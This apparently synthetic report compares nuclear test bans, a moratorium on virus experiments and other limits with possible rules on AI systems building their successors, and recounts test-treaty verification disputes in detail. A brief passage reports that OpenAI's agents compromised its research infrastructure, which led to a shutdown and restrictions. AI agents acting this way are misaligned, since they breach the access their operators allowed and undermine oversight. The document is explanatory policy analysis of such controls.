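# Threshold bans and comprehensive bans in arms control and biotechnology as models for limits on AI

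## What are threshold bans and comprehensive bans, and why do they matter for AI?

A government that wants to restrain AI systems from building their own successors can ban the work outright, ban it above some threshold, or allow it case by case after a review. Governments have faced a similar choice over nuclear tests, missile exports, experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and heritable changes to the human genome. They have tried all three approaches across these activities, and some of the limits are more than fifty years old, long enough to judge how well they have lasted.

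A comprehensive ban, or total ban, forbids an activity at any scale. A threshold ban forbids it only above a stated quantity. Fewer people object to a threshold ban because most can carry on as before. But somebody has to choose the threshold and measure activity against it, and it may stop making sense as technology changes. A total ban needs no threshold, but it does need a definition of the forbidden activity, and it requires everyone to give the activity up, including those whose version of it was harmless.

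### The kinds of limit

Besides these two there are three other kinds of limit that matter for the comparison with AI. One example of each of the five:

- Threshold ban: a 1974 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union barred underground nuclear tests with a yield (the energy of the explosion, expressed as a weight of TNT) above 150 kilotons.
- Category ban, which forbids one kind or setting of an activity and leaves the others free: a 1963 treaty barred nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, and left underground tests alone.
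- Comprehensive ban: a 1996 treaty forbids any nuclear test explosion, however small.
- Moratorium, a halt that its makers mean to be temporary, with or without stated conditions for ending it: in 2014 the United States government stopped funding certain experiments that could make influenza, SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous.
- Conditional pathway, a procedure that permits an otherwise forbidden activity once listed conditions are met and a reviewer agrees: in 2017 the same government lifted that halt and put a case-by-case review in its place.

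Real rules mix threshold and comprehensive bans. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which most people would call a total ban, lets police use riot control agents on a crowd but forbids soldiers to use them on an enemy. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study by Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives this example and a neater one, the ban on blinding lasers. That ban is absolute for lasers that blind permanently but allows "dazzlers" that blind for a moment. Scharre and Lamberth credit part of its success to this narrow scope, because armies lost little by obeying. Thresholds can also be combined with approval pathways, so that an applicant who crosses the line has to persuade a reviewer instead of being prohibited outright.

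Limits also differ in the stage at which they apply. CNAS notes that some arms agreements block access to the underlying technology, while the land-mine ban forbids making and stockpiling the weapon. Others cap how many weapons a state may own, or restrict only their use in war. A government could likewise control AI at different stages, by limiting access to chips, the building of a system, its release, or what its users do with it.

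### What the AI terms mean

The AI models discussed here are very large sets of numbers that a computer uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Developers set those numbers in a training run, in which thousands of chips process a huge body of examples and adjust the numbers a little at a time, often for weeks or months. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training makes the behavior that scored well more likely. A FLOP (floating-point operation) is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. The number of FLOP used to train a model is its training compute, and many proposals for a threshold on AI would set it as an amount of training compute. A capability threshold is a level of measured ability at which a developer or a law requires further safeguards, regardless of how much training compute the model used.

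AI R&D automation means that AI systems do the research and engineering that produces new AI systems. *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's report on its own research staff, divides this work into six phases, using a scheme from the research group Epoch AI: deciding what to work on, designing the idea, building the code and data, running the training, analysing the results and communicating them. Most of the automation so far has been in the middle phases. Agents do this work. They are programs in which a model carries out a long computer task by itself.

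A successor system is the new model that an existing model helps to build. That help can range from fixing a bug in the training code to doing all the work without people. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, defines as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, adds that nobody has achieved this yet and that it is not inevitable. A law against AI building its successors would have to specify where in this range the ban begins.

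### How much of the research AI already does

The developers' own figures for 2026 are the main reason the choice is no longer hypothetical, but they measure different things.

Anthropic reported that by May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the true gain, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

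Judgement about what to try next is harder to hand over to AI than writing code. To test this judgement, Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked each what it would do. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the human or the model had made the better suggestion. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 won 64%. This is weak evidence that Claude matches a researcher's judgement, because Anthropic chose moments when the human had made a mistake and because Claude did the judging. The upward trend is more informative, because every model had the same advantages.

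In September Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The following month, EconoTimes' *Claude Rated "Lead" for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026) emphasized that none of the work was fully autonomous.

So Anthropic could, within a few months, truthfully give its level of automation as 80%, 26% or zero, depending on whether it counted the code AI wrote, the work AI led or the work AI did completely independently. If a law banned AI R&D automation "above one half", Anthropic would exceed the limit by the first measure and be well under it by the other two.

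By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June. But an hour of an agent's time is not worth an hour of a researcher's. Among tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of those the agents completed successfully had needed a human to step in at least once. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI nonetheless says it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, and it aims for an automated researcher by March 2028.

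All of this is self-reported. The best outside check comes from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models. It accepts no payment from AI companies for this work, but they give it access and free use of their models. METR spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports METR's conclusion that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that much of the speed-up probably came from AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the assessment's estimate based on benchmark scores alone, which was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

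The doubling may not extend to messy tasks that no program can grade. METR also understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the work. Still, METR has no evident reason to flatter Anthropic, and its finding agrees in direction with the company's own numbers.

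People are already debating several of these kinds of limit. In June Anthropic called for a verifiable global mechanism to slow or temporarily pause the most advanced AI development, which would be a moratorium. The company wants the mechanism to be global because a laboratory that paused alone would only change who leads, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that recursive self-improvement "must be pursued very carefully, if at all", which is compatible with either a conditional pathway or a comprehensive ban. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported his call for a slowdown, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, disagreed with it.

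### What it means for a limit to hold up

We need to define success before we can learn from older limits. CNAS considers arms control successful when it restrains how states develop, build, deploy or use weapons. Scharre and Lamberth add that success comes in degrees and sometimes lasts only until technology or politics changes. This definition is a sensible starting point, but it combines several things that do not always occur together in practice, so this comparison uses five tests.

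The first is compliance, or whether those who accepted the limit keep to it. Early in the twentieth century, states tried to restrict submarine warfare and the bombing of cities from the air. Governments held back at the start of a war but abandoned the restraint once commanders found how hard it was to fight within the rules. Compliance also has to be monitored. Every monitoring system has a detection limit, the smallest violation it can find and identify with stated confidence, and below that limit nobody can tell compliance from cheating. Parties often resist better monitoring even when they don't intend to cheat, because the openness that would reassure a rival can also expose a weakness. The METR redactions are a commercial version of this. NDTV reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended them by saying the missing details could serve as a roadmap for others to go faster.

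A rule survives as long as its text remains in force. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear missiles, lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew in 2002.

A rule can also erode, meaning that it loses its effect through gaming, reinterpretation or technical change while its text stays in force. Whether a rule keeps its meaning therefore needs a separate test. That test matters most for thresholds, because a threshold usually limits a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the actual danger, and the two can drift apart. The METR assessment gives reason for concern about this. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's acceleration. If that is right, the same number of FLOP produces a more capable model each year, and the rate of improvement is increasing.

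Even perfect compliance with a ban can do nothing to reduce the danger if the parties that comply aren't the ones that pose it. Scharre and Lamberth cite the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who observes that it would be hard to call a weapons ban a success if most of the world ratified it but the states that make or use the weapon did not.

The last test is how much is given up for the limit, including the concessions needed to get agreement and the good work that the limit prevents. A limit on AI could prevent a lot of good work. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher could also be an automated safety researcher, in which case banning one would ban the other. OpenAI is defending its own programme, and it concedes in the same report that it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely. But if its argument is even partly right, a ban would prevent some useful safety research.

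OpenAI's conduct in the summer of 2026 shows how a limit can pass one of these tests and fail another. On 20 July, after finding that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down the service it used for training and then restored it under heavy restrictions. It placed a two-week moratorium on reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for deployment, while some other work resumed under stronger controls. On 7 August, preliminary evidence emerged that a model called Astra might have reached the "critical" level for cyberattack skills, a capability threshold in OpenAI's safety rules. From then on, researchers could run Astra only in higher-security environments. This restriction resembles a conditional pathway, but it had no outside reviewer.

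The researchers appear to have complied. In the week after 7 August, the computing power used for models of Astra's class fell by a further 59.2%, while the computing power used for other models rose by 17.2%. The rise offset about 85% of the fall because other models were already using much more computing power. The percentages imply that they had been using nearly three times as much, and that total computing power in the training work OpenAI analysed dropped by only about 2%.

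The restriction did almost nothing to slow research, but OpenAI imposed it for security and did not intend it to slow anything. A week of data from one company is also weak evidence. OpenAI thinks that compute "will naturally be channeled into alternative uses" whenever new controls arrive, and that any discussion of the pace of AI should cover what happens to the computing power a limit frees up.

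## Why did the first nuclear test ban leave underground tests out?

Between 1958 and 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tried to end all nuclear testing but settled for a ban on tests everywhere except underground. They then moved their testing underground, much as OpenAI moved computing power to other models when it restricted Astra.

### A halt without a treaty

The three countries held 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified American documents. The public was alarmed by fallout, the radioactive material that an explosion throws into the air and that later comes down over a wide area. In 1954, fallout from Bravo, a 15-megaton American test in the Pacific, reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. A US government study completed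 in 2001 tentatively concluded that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States.

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet government announced that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did the same. It had just finished a series of tests, and the Americans were about to start one. President Eisenhower went ahead with the American series, made it larger, and in August offered a one-year halt from 31 October. Both sides hurried to test before that date. *Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell, 2023), a study of Cold War nuclear bargaining, counts 17 Soviet tests in September and October, and two more in early November, after the halt was due to begin, which Eisenhower let pass.

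This moratorium covered every kind of test, but it was informal, with no treaty and no inspectors. The American promise lapsed at the start of 1960 because Eisenhower had declared the United States free to resume testing, though he did not resume it. France, which had promised nothing, exploded its first bomb that February. Eisenhower also approved a few experiments with a nuclear yield of less than one pound of TNT, which in McDonnell's view broke at least the spirit of the moratorium.

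The halt nevertheless lasted almost three years. In April 1961 American intelligence judged that the Soviets had probably not tested in secret, because being caught would have done them too much harm. This was an informed guess, since the head of the CIA admitted that detecting a small test would take luck. On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union openly announced that it would resume testing, and it did so two days later. The United States resumed underground testing on 15 September.

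A Soviet negotiator later explained that the Americans had been ahead in weapons development and that his country could not let them keep the advantage. A freeze does favour whoever is leading when it starts. But relations had soured over Berlin, and the Americans were also moving towards ending the freeze. In early August President Kennedy had told his National Security Council that the United States should clearly resume testing fairly soon.

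The moratorium ended when a government openly resumed testing, not through the secret cheating that negotiators had spent three years trying to rule out. Inspectors could not have prevented an open resumption. At most, an agreement on inspection might have turned the moratorium into a treaty, which would have been harder to leave. In 1962 the four nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests (Kimball and Boese, 2003, *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*).

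### Three inspections or seven

During the moratorium, negotiators in Geneva tried to write a permanent ban on all tests. The hard part was detecting secret underground tests. Underground explosions and earthquakes both send seismic waves through the earth, and smaller explosions are harder to tell apart from earthquakes, partly because small earthquakes are much more common than large ones.

In the summer of 1958, a conference of Western and Soviet scientists concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons. The Americans then studied the signals from their own underground tests that autumn, and by January 1959 Eisenhower's science adviser was telling him that the detection limit was closer to 20 kilotons than five. The Soviets dismissed the new data as a diversion.

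They were right to doubt it. Burr and Montford report that the US Air Force had greatly overestimated how often small earthquakes occur in the Soviet Union, and that its work was so secret that nobody found the mistake for several years. Meanwhile, it shaped American policy. In July 1959 Eisenhower heard that catching small tests would mean inspecting about 1,715 seismic events a year, and he concluded that controlling underground tests looked impossible. Some of the difficulty was real, since a country could muffle a test by setting it off in a large cavity.

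In the spring of 1960, a threshold nearly saved the talks. Eisenhower proposed to ban all tests in the atmosphere and under water, but to ban underground tests only above a seismic magnitude of 4.75 (about 20 kilotons), where monitoring was thought adequate. The Soviets accepted, provided that everyone also refrained from smaller tests while scientists studied how to detect them. The leaders were to settle the length of this moratorium and the number of inspections at a summit in Paris, but the summit collapsed after the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane over their territory on 1 May.

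An inspection meant sending a team to the site of a suspicious event. The Americans wanted 20 a year, a figure based on inspecting a fifth of the unidentified events above the threshold. The Soviets offered three, but withdrew the offer in November 1961. In December 1962 Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, again offered two or three, apparently believing that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had said two to four would be enough. Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten. The two sides never settled who was right. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, a State Department account, notes that Dean had met his Soviet counterpart without an interpreter. By February 1963, according to TIME, the Americans had lowered their demand to seven. Kennedy was privately willing to consider six or even five.

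By a rough calculation, seven inspections would have been about twice as likely as three to reach the site of a secret test. The American figures imply about 100 unidentified events a year. If ten of those were secret tests and inspectors picked sites at random, three visits would have had about a 27% chance of reaching at least one test site, and seven visits about a 53% chance. Real inspectors would have improved their odds by choosing the most suspicious events, but they might also have visited the right place and found nothing. Either number of inspections would have put a cheating country at some risk of being caught while leaving plenty of doubt.

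Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an essay that applies this history to monitoring AI, calls both numbers political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept. Nobody could have derived either from seismology. He draws on Nancy Gallagher's *The politics of verification* (1999), a history of the disputes over monitoring a test ban. In Daley's summary, Gallagher argues that science limits the range of reasonable answers but does not determine which one to adopt. Instruments have known detection limits, and methods of evasion have drawbacks. Politicians have to decide how much of the remaining risk is tolerable, and opponents of a treaty can present any remaining risk as a reason to reject it.

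The American debate fits this description. In March 1959 Eisenhower's officials were willing to accept an imperfect verification system if it gave a reasonable level of deterrence, while conservative Republicans in the Senate wanted one that left no room for cheating. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, saw some risk in the American offer on inspections but thought the risk would be greater without a treaty. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), written for Congress, later argued that a total ban always leaves some room for cheating because every seismic network has a detection limit. It added that a ban can still be worth having if its benefits outweigh the violations that might go undetected.

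The technical argument was more than a pretext. Eisenhower wanted a test ban, and the faulty earthquake estimates helped persuade him that a complete one could not work.

The Soviet objection to inspectors was also political, and it had some basis. Eisenhower hoped that inspection would open Soviet society to outside observers. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". When the final talks opened in Moscow on 15 July 1963, he refused to allow even one inspection. Daley adds that the two sides still disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, so a compromise on five inspections might not have produced a treaty.

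### A ban that needed no inspectors

The negotiators finished a narrower treaty in ten days. The Partial Test Ban Treaty, also called the Limited Test Ban Treaty, forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It allows them underground unless their radioactive debris spreads beyond the borders of the country that set them off.

The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that leaving out underground tests removed the need for on-site inspections. An explosion in the open air makes sound waves and electromagnetic signals that distant instruments can detect, and it releases debris that aircraft can sample. The scientists of 1958 had expected their network to detect atmospheric tests as small as one kiloton. Foreign inspectors would therefore not have to enter a Soviet test site to tell such an explosion from an earthquake.

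In January 1959 John McCone, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, who wanted testing to continue, proposed a ban on atmospheric tests that would allow underground testing until the monitoring problems were solved. The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, worried that countries without nuclear weapons would use this exemption to develop them. Khrushchev rejected an atmospheric ban in 1959 and again in 1961. He agreed to one in July 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments, because it avoided the dispute over inspectors.

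Kennedy still needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve the treaty. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, could probably have defeated it by testifying against it. He won their support by promising an aggressive programme of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, and it took effect on 10 October 1963.

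### The record after 1963

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in the atmosphere. The treaty remained in force after the Soviet Union dissolved, and by 2003 it had 124 parties. The boundary it set has also stayed clear, because better warhead designs do not make an explosion in the air easier to confuse with one underground. Better designs can, however, change what a limit on explosive yield prevents.

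France and China never signed the treaty. France carried out 50 atmospheric tests in the South Pacific, the last in 1974, and China carried out 23 between 1964 and 1980. Their total of 73 compares with 231 by the three treaty powers in the six years to 1958. A count of tests is only a loose guide to fallout, because one large explosion can release more than many small ones. But the end of American, Soviet and British atmospheric testing removed most of the fallout problem, and Burr and Montford call the treaty a significant international public health success.

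Underground tests sometimes released radioactivity into the air. In 1989 two Soviet tests accidentally vented radioactive material (van der Vink and Paine 1993, *The Politics of Verification*). Such a leak violates the treaty only if the debris crosses a border, so a government can contaminate its own territory without breaking the rule. The leaks led to a protest movement against the test site in Kazakhstan, where the last test took place in October 1989.

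The treaty did little to slow weapons development. In August 1963, the month of the signing, American officials were already preparing a series of larger underground tests. Van der Vink and Paine count approximately 220 American and 278 Soviet explosions in the 14 years after April 1976, when a later limit on the size of underground tests took effect. That is about 35 a year for two countries, compared with about 38 a year in the atmosphere for three countries in 1953-58. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the test treaties then in force, including the later limits on yield, had not prevented the development of new types of warheads and bombs.

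Kennedy also hoped to keep other countries from getting the bomb. China tested one the following year, and India, Israel and Pakistan later became nuclear powers. The higher cost of underground testing may have discouraged some countries, but it was open to any country that could afford it.

Kimball and Boese think the treaty also unexpectedly removed much of the pressure for a complete ban, because it mostly ended fallout, the part of the arms race that people could see and that made them fear for their children. Fear of fallout had helped bring about both the moratorium and the 1963 treaty, but negotiators did not complete a total ban until 1996, which is consistent with this view. The Kazakh protests are further evidence, since opposition grew quickly when an underground test released radioactivity.

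A complete ban was out of reach in the summer of 1963. Five years of protest had not produced one, Khrushchev would not accept any inspectors, and the Joint Chiefs wanted to test in every environment. Without the partial treaty, the likely alternative was more testing in the air. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment found that public interest was still strong, with new proposals for tighter limits coming before Congress every year. Van der Vink and Paine blame much of the later delay on American administrations that wanted to keep developing new weapons.

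The treaty probably weakened public pressure, but that alone seems unlikely to have prevented a full ban. Kennedy's bargain with the Joint Chiefs may have done more harm, because it gave the weapons laboratories more money and a large testing programme to defend.

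## Did the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests hold?

The 1963 treaty did not limit underground testing, and the first limit came in 1974. The United States and the Soviet Union very probably both obeyed it, although the American government said for most of the 1980s that the Soviets did not. The limit was so high that neither country gave up much by obeying it.

### Where the number came from

President Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 3 July 1974. They had failed to agree on their missile forces and wanted the summit to produce some agreement. The treaty bars underground tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, but does not limit the number of smaller tests.

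The proposed limit doubled before the treaty was signed. According to van der Vink and Paine, the head of the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 when he reached Moscow. Before the Soviets could reply, Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, learned overnight that the defence secretary would accept nothing below 150, and he raised the offer. Seismic stations outside the Soviet Union could have monitored any of the three limits. The 150-kiloton limit was attractive because it hardly disturbed the American weapons programme. It also removed a possible Soviet advantage, because large explosions in Nevada had caused damage in Las Vegas, while the Soviets could test far bigger devices on the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya.

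The limit did not apply until April 1976, and both countries used the delay to run tests that would soon be banned, much as they had in the last weeks before the 1958 moratorium. The United States tested new warheads and bombs at two to seven times the coming limit. In 1987 the director of Lawrence Livermore, one of the two American laboratories that design nuclear weapons, told the Senate that these tests had supplied the data for the warheads of the MX and Trident II missiles and for the B83 bomb. On the Soviet side, *Yields of Soviet underground nuclear explosions at Novaya Zemlya, 1964-1976*, a seismic study, identifies a cluster of six explosions near 500 kilotons. Several of them look like tests of warheads for missiles that entered service in the late 1970s.

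The delay was meant to leave time for a second treaty. Both countries had experimented with nuclear explosions for civilian work such as digging canals and creating underground gas stores, and a government could have passed off a weapons test above the limit as an excavation. The Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty of May 1976 closed this loophole by applying the same 150-kiloton limit to each civilian explosion. It allowed a group of charges fired together to total up to 1,500 kilotons.

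Designers cannot predict a yield exactly, so the two governments also agreed that "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would not count as violations, although either side could ask for consultations about them. Officials called this the "whoops" clause. It was fair to honest designers, but it meant that a single test slightly over the limit did not prove a violation.

### Estimating a yield from a distance

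Seismic stations all over the world can detect and identify an explosion of 150 kilotons. Measuring its size is harder. A seismologist takes the height of the first waves to arrive, called P waves, which travel through the body of the Earth much as sound travels through air. Dividing by the wave's period, taking the logarithm and correcting for distance gives a magnitude, and the average over many stations gives the magnitude of the event, m. Past explosions of known yield then supply the constants a and b in the formula

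m = a + b log10(Y)

where Y is the yield in kilotons.

The constants depend on the test site. American scientists had worked out their values from explosions in Nevada and French ones in the Sahara. Nevada is geologically active, and the hot, perhaps partly molten rock deep beneath it absorbs much of a P wave's energy. The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, sits on old, cold, solid rock that transmits the waves well. The same bomb therefore produces a stronger signal in Kazakhstan than in Nevada.

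The constants that the American government used are classified, but later published research gives these formulas for the two sites:

- Semipalatinsk: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log10(Y)
- Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log10(Y)

A Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons would be lawful. The logarithm of 150 is 2.176, so the first formula gives a magnitude of 4.45 + 1.63, or 6.08. An analyst who applies the Nevada formula to that magnitude would get log10(Y) = (6.08 − 3.92) / 0.81 = 2.67, or about 465 kilotons, which is more than three times the limit.

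The Americans had already seen this with their own 1965 test on an Alaskan island, for which the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons when the actual yield was 80. The remedy is to subtract the difference in magnitude between the two sites, called the bias correction, before converting to yield. In the example above, the right correction is 0.4.

Seismic readings vary even with the right correction. In the 1970s and 1980s American officials described the seismic method as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95% of the readings of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Half would fall between 118 and 190. If a country tests right at the limit, about half of its lawful tests will therefore read above it. The Office of Technology Assessment calculated that if the Soviets conducted 20 tests at exactly 150 kilotons, there was a 92% chance that at least one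 would read 225 or more.

The scatter is also a problem for a country that cheats. A 300-kiloton test has less than one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 kilotons or below, and the chance of this happening in two such tests is about one in 1,600. A Defense Department witness gave Congress a different impression, testifying that when a Soviet test was measured at 150 kilotons, the true figure could, "with 95 percent probability", be as much as double that. This made the far edge of the range sound like a likely result.

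The Office of Technology Assessment compared checking compliance with the limit to enforcing a speed limit, since police do not ticket a driver whom radar shows at 58.7 miles an hour in a 55 zone. By that standard, only a reading of about 180 or 190 kilotons would indicate a likely violation. A country might therefore get away with one test slightly over the limit, but it could not count on hiding a series of tests at twice the limit.

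This reasoning holds only for random errors. A mistake in the bias correction would skew the yield estimate for every test at a site in the same direction, and if it made Soviet tests look too small, the Soviets could exploit it repeatedly. The dispute over compliance was therefore mostly about the size of the correction.

### The charge of cheating

When the limit took effect in 1976, the US Air Force office that monitored foreign tests began reporting Soviet yields well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested privately, and the Soviets rejected the claim. In 1977 the office's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the office's estimates needed a bias correction. But the panel recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, to make sure it did not underestimate Soviet tests. That choice reduced the risk of missing a violation but made false accusations more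 likely. In the worked example, a lawful 150-kiloton test would still be estimated at more than 260 kilotons after half the correction.

The United States repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations between 1981 and 1990. *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984), from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, argued that the Carter White House ordered a new method that halved the estimates of Soviet test yields because it did not want to confront Moscow.

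The Heritage Foundation also had a better argument, which did not depend on the correction. Tests at the same site share the same bias, so analysts can compare them with each other, and the Soviet tests after 1978 were about twice as powerful as those from 1976 to 1978. If the later tests were at the 150-kiloton limit, the earlier ones were at 75 kilotons. The Heritage Foundation found it incredible that the Soviets would hold themselves to half the limit for almost three years, especially when they were introducing missiles with much larger warheads.

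The increase was real, and the Office of Technology Assessment acknowledged it. But a similar pattern had appeared at the Kazakh site in the two years before the treaty, and the Soviets may have moved their larger tests there from Novaya Zemlya. Neither observation proves that the later tests were lawful. Even if the comparison shows that yields doubled, it can't show whether they rose from 75 to 150 kilotons or from 150 to 300. An analyst needs the bias correction to determine that.

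The evidence for a large correction was strong. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, blamed the "incorrect claims of Soviet cheating" on a failure to account for the geology of the two sites. Evernden was a geophysicist at the US Geological Survey and Marsh a defence analyst at Argonne National Laboratory. Several other kinds of measurement, including those of heat flowing out of the ground, pointed to unusually hot rock under the western United States. Seismic waves that travel along the Earth's surface mostly avoid this rock, and comparing them with P waves at both sites suggested a correction of 0.3 to 0.4.

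The seismologist Lynn Sykes and his colleagues applied a correction of 0.35 to the six largest Kazakh explosions of 1976 to 1986. They estimated an average yield of 153 kilotons from P waves alone, and 150 when they added surface waves where available. The highest combined estimate was 161 kilotons. With a somewhat lower correction, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests appeared to exceed the limit, but so did about as many American tests under the same method.

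Some of these sources involve the same people. Van der Vink directed the Office of Technology Assessment study before he and Paine wrote about the dispute, and Sykes sat on the study's advisory panel. The most persuasive evidence of Soviet compliance therefore comes from Livermore, whose statistical studies found Soviet testing consistent with a 150-kiloton limit. The weapons laboratories had led the opposition to limits on testing, so Livermore had no obvious motive to clear the Soviet Union.

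The Reagan administration kept to its finding that the Soviet Union was likely violating the limit. In June 1988 a congressional committee asked the director of the arms control agency to explain the finding. He replied that the United States could not verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt, and added, "That is why we say that it is likely the Soviets are violating". But an inability to prove compliance is not evidence of a violation. By February 1990 the Bush administration was saying only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit.

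In the early 1990s, Russia announced yields for some of the Kazakh tests. *Seismic Magnitudes of Underground Nuclear Explosion Signals and Their Uses* (2020), a reanalysis of the seismic records, reports a remarkably good fit between those yields and the measured magnitudes. The fit is limited evidence that the yields are accurate, because understating every yield by the same proportion would have produced an equally good fit with a different constant. Still, the announced yields agree with what the geology predicts. An occasional small breach remains possible, but regular Soviet testing at twice the limit looks very unlikely.

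### Measuring each other's bombs

The original treaty included a way to settle much of this. After ratification, each country would give the other geological data and the yields of two past tests for each distinct testing area, which would have helped determine the correction. But President Carter set the treaty aside to pursue a total ban, and the Senate later declined to approve it, partly because senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests accurately enough. The data exchange did not take place until June 1988. The Heritage Foundation objected that the Soviets could supply false yields, which was a fair criticism because nobody could check the data.

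President Reagan wanted yields measured at the test site, and his administration proposed a technique called CORRTEX. Technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and the speed at which it shortens indicates the yield. The administration claimed accuracy within a factor of 1.3 for tests above 50 kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment answered that seismic stations could be as accurate, without a foreign crew at each test, once the Soviet site had been calibrated with a few explosions of known yield.

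CORRTEX also requires the tester to drill a hole for the inspectors in advance, so it cannot detect a secret test and is useless for policing a total ban. Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior post at the Pentagon, wrote in 1988 that officials who hoped to hold off a total ban regarded these limitations "as virtues". His account supports van der Vink and Paine's view that the verification dispute was mainly a delaying tactic, although officials could also have sincerely wanted better measurements of large Soviet tests.

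In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country let the other measure one of its explosions. The American test came first, in Nevada in August, with several dozen Soviet scientists watching. The Washington Post reported that CORRTEX put the yield at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the limit. The Soviet news agency TASS announced that distant Soviet seismic stations had measured 140 kilotons, the yield the test's designers had planned. The State Department declared that the test conformed to the treaty. It was probably right, since a reading of 163 is well within the margin of error for a lawful test, but the administration had not given Soviet tests the same benefit of the doubt. The Soviet test followed in September. The American government refused to publish its yield, even though, according to van der Vink and Paine, the Soviets had agreed to its release.

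The two governments then completed new protocols that provided for on-site measurement of large explosions, and on 25 September 1990 the Senate approved both treaties by 98 votes to 0. The Soviet Union carried out its last nuclear test a month later.

### What the limit changed in weapons programmes

The limit had some effect on weapons design. The Heritage Foundation complained that the MX and Trident II missiles had to carry older, less advanced warhead designs because designers had tested only those at full yield before 1976. The laboratories also could not test the versions the military would deploy at full yield. Two Livermore officials blamed the treaty for what others called a technical plateau in warhead design. The Heritage Foundation wanted the treaty rejected and had reason to emphasise its drawbacks, but these examples are specific enough to take seriously.

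The limit amounted to a freeze on the design of large warheads. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had to give up the large warheads it already had, and a Pentagon witness told Congress in 1987 that most Soviet intercontinental missiles carried warheads of around 500 kilotons. Designers also got better at using smaller tests to calculate how a weapon would perform at full yield.

Missiles became more accurate too, and a warhead that lands closer to its target can destroy it with a smaller explosion. High-yield tests therefore mattered less each year. The limit eroded without any cheating, because yield became a worse proxy for a test's military value. The Heritage Foundation disputed part of this, arguing that the most heavily protected Soviet targets would still require very large warheads.

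The treaty did not reduce the number of tests. From 1984 to 1987 the United States carried out 62 underground explosions and the Soviet Union 61, even though the Soviets stopped testing for 19 of those 48 months.

### The case for a much lower limit

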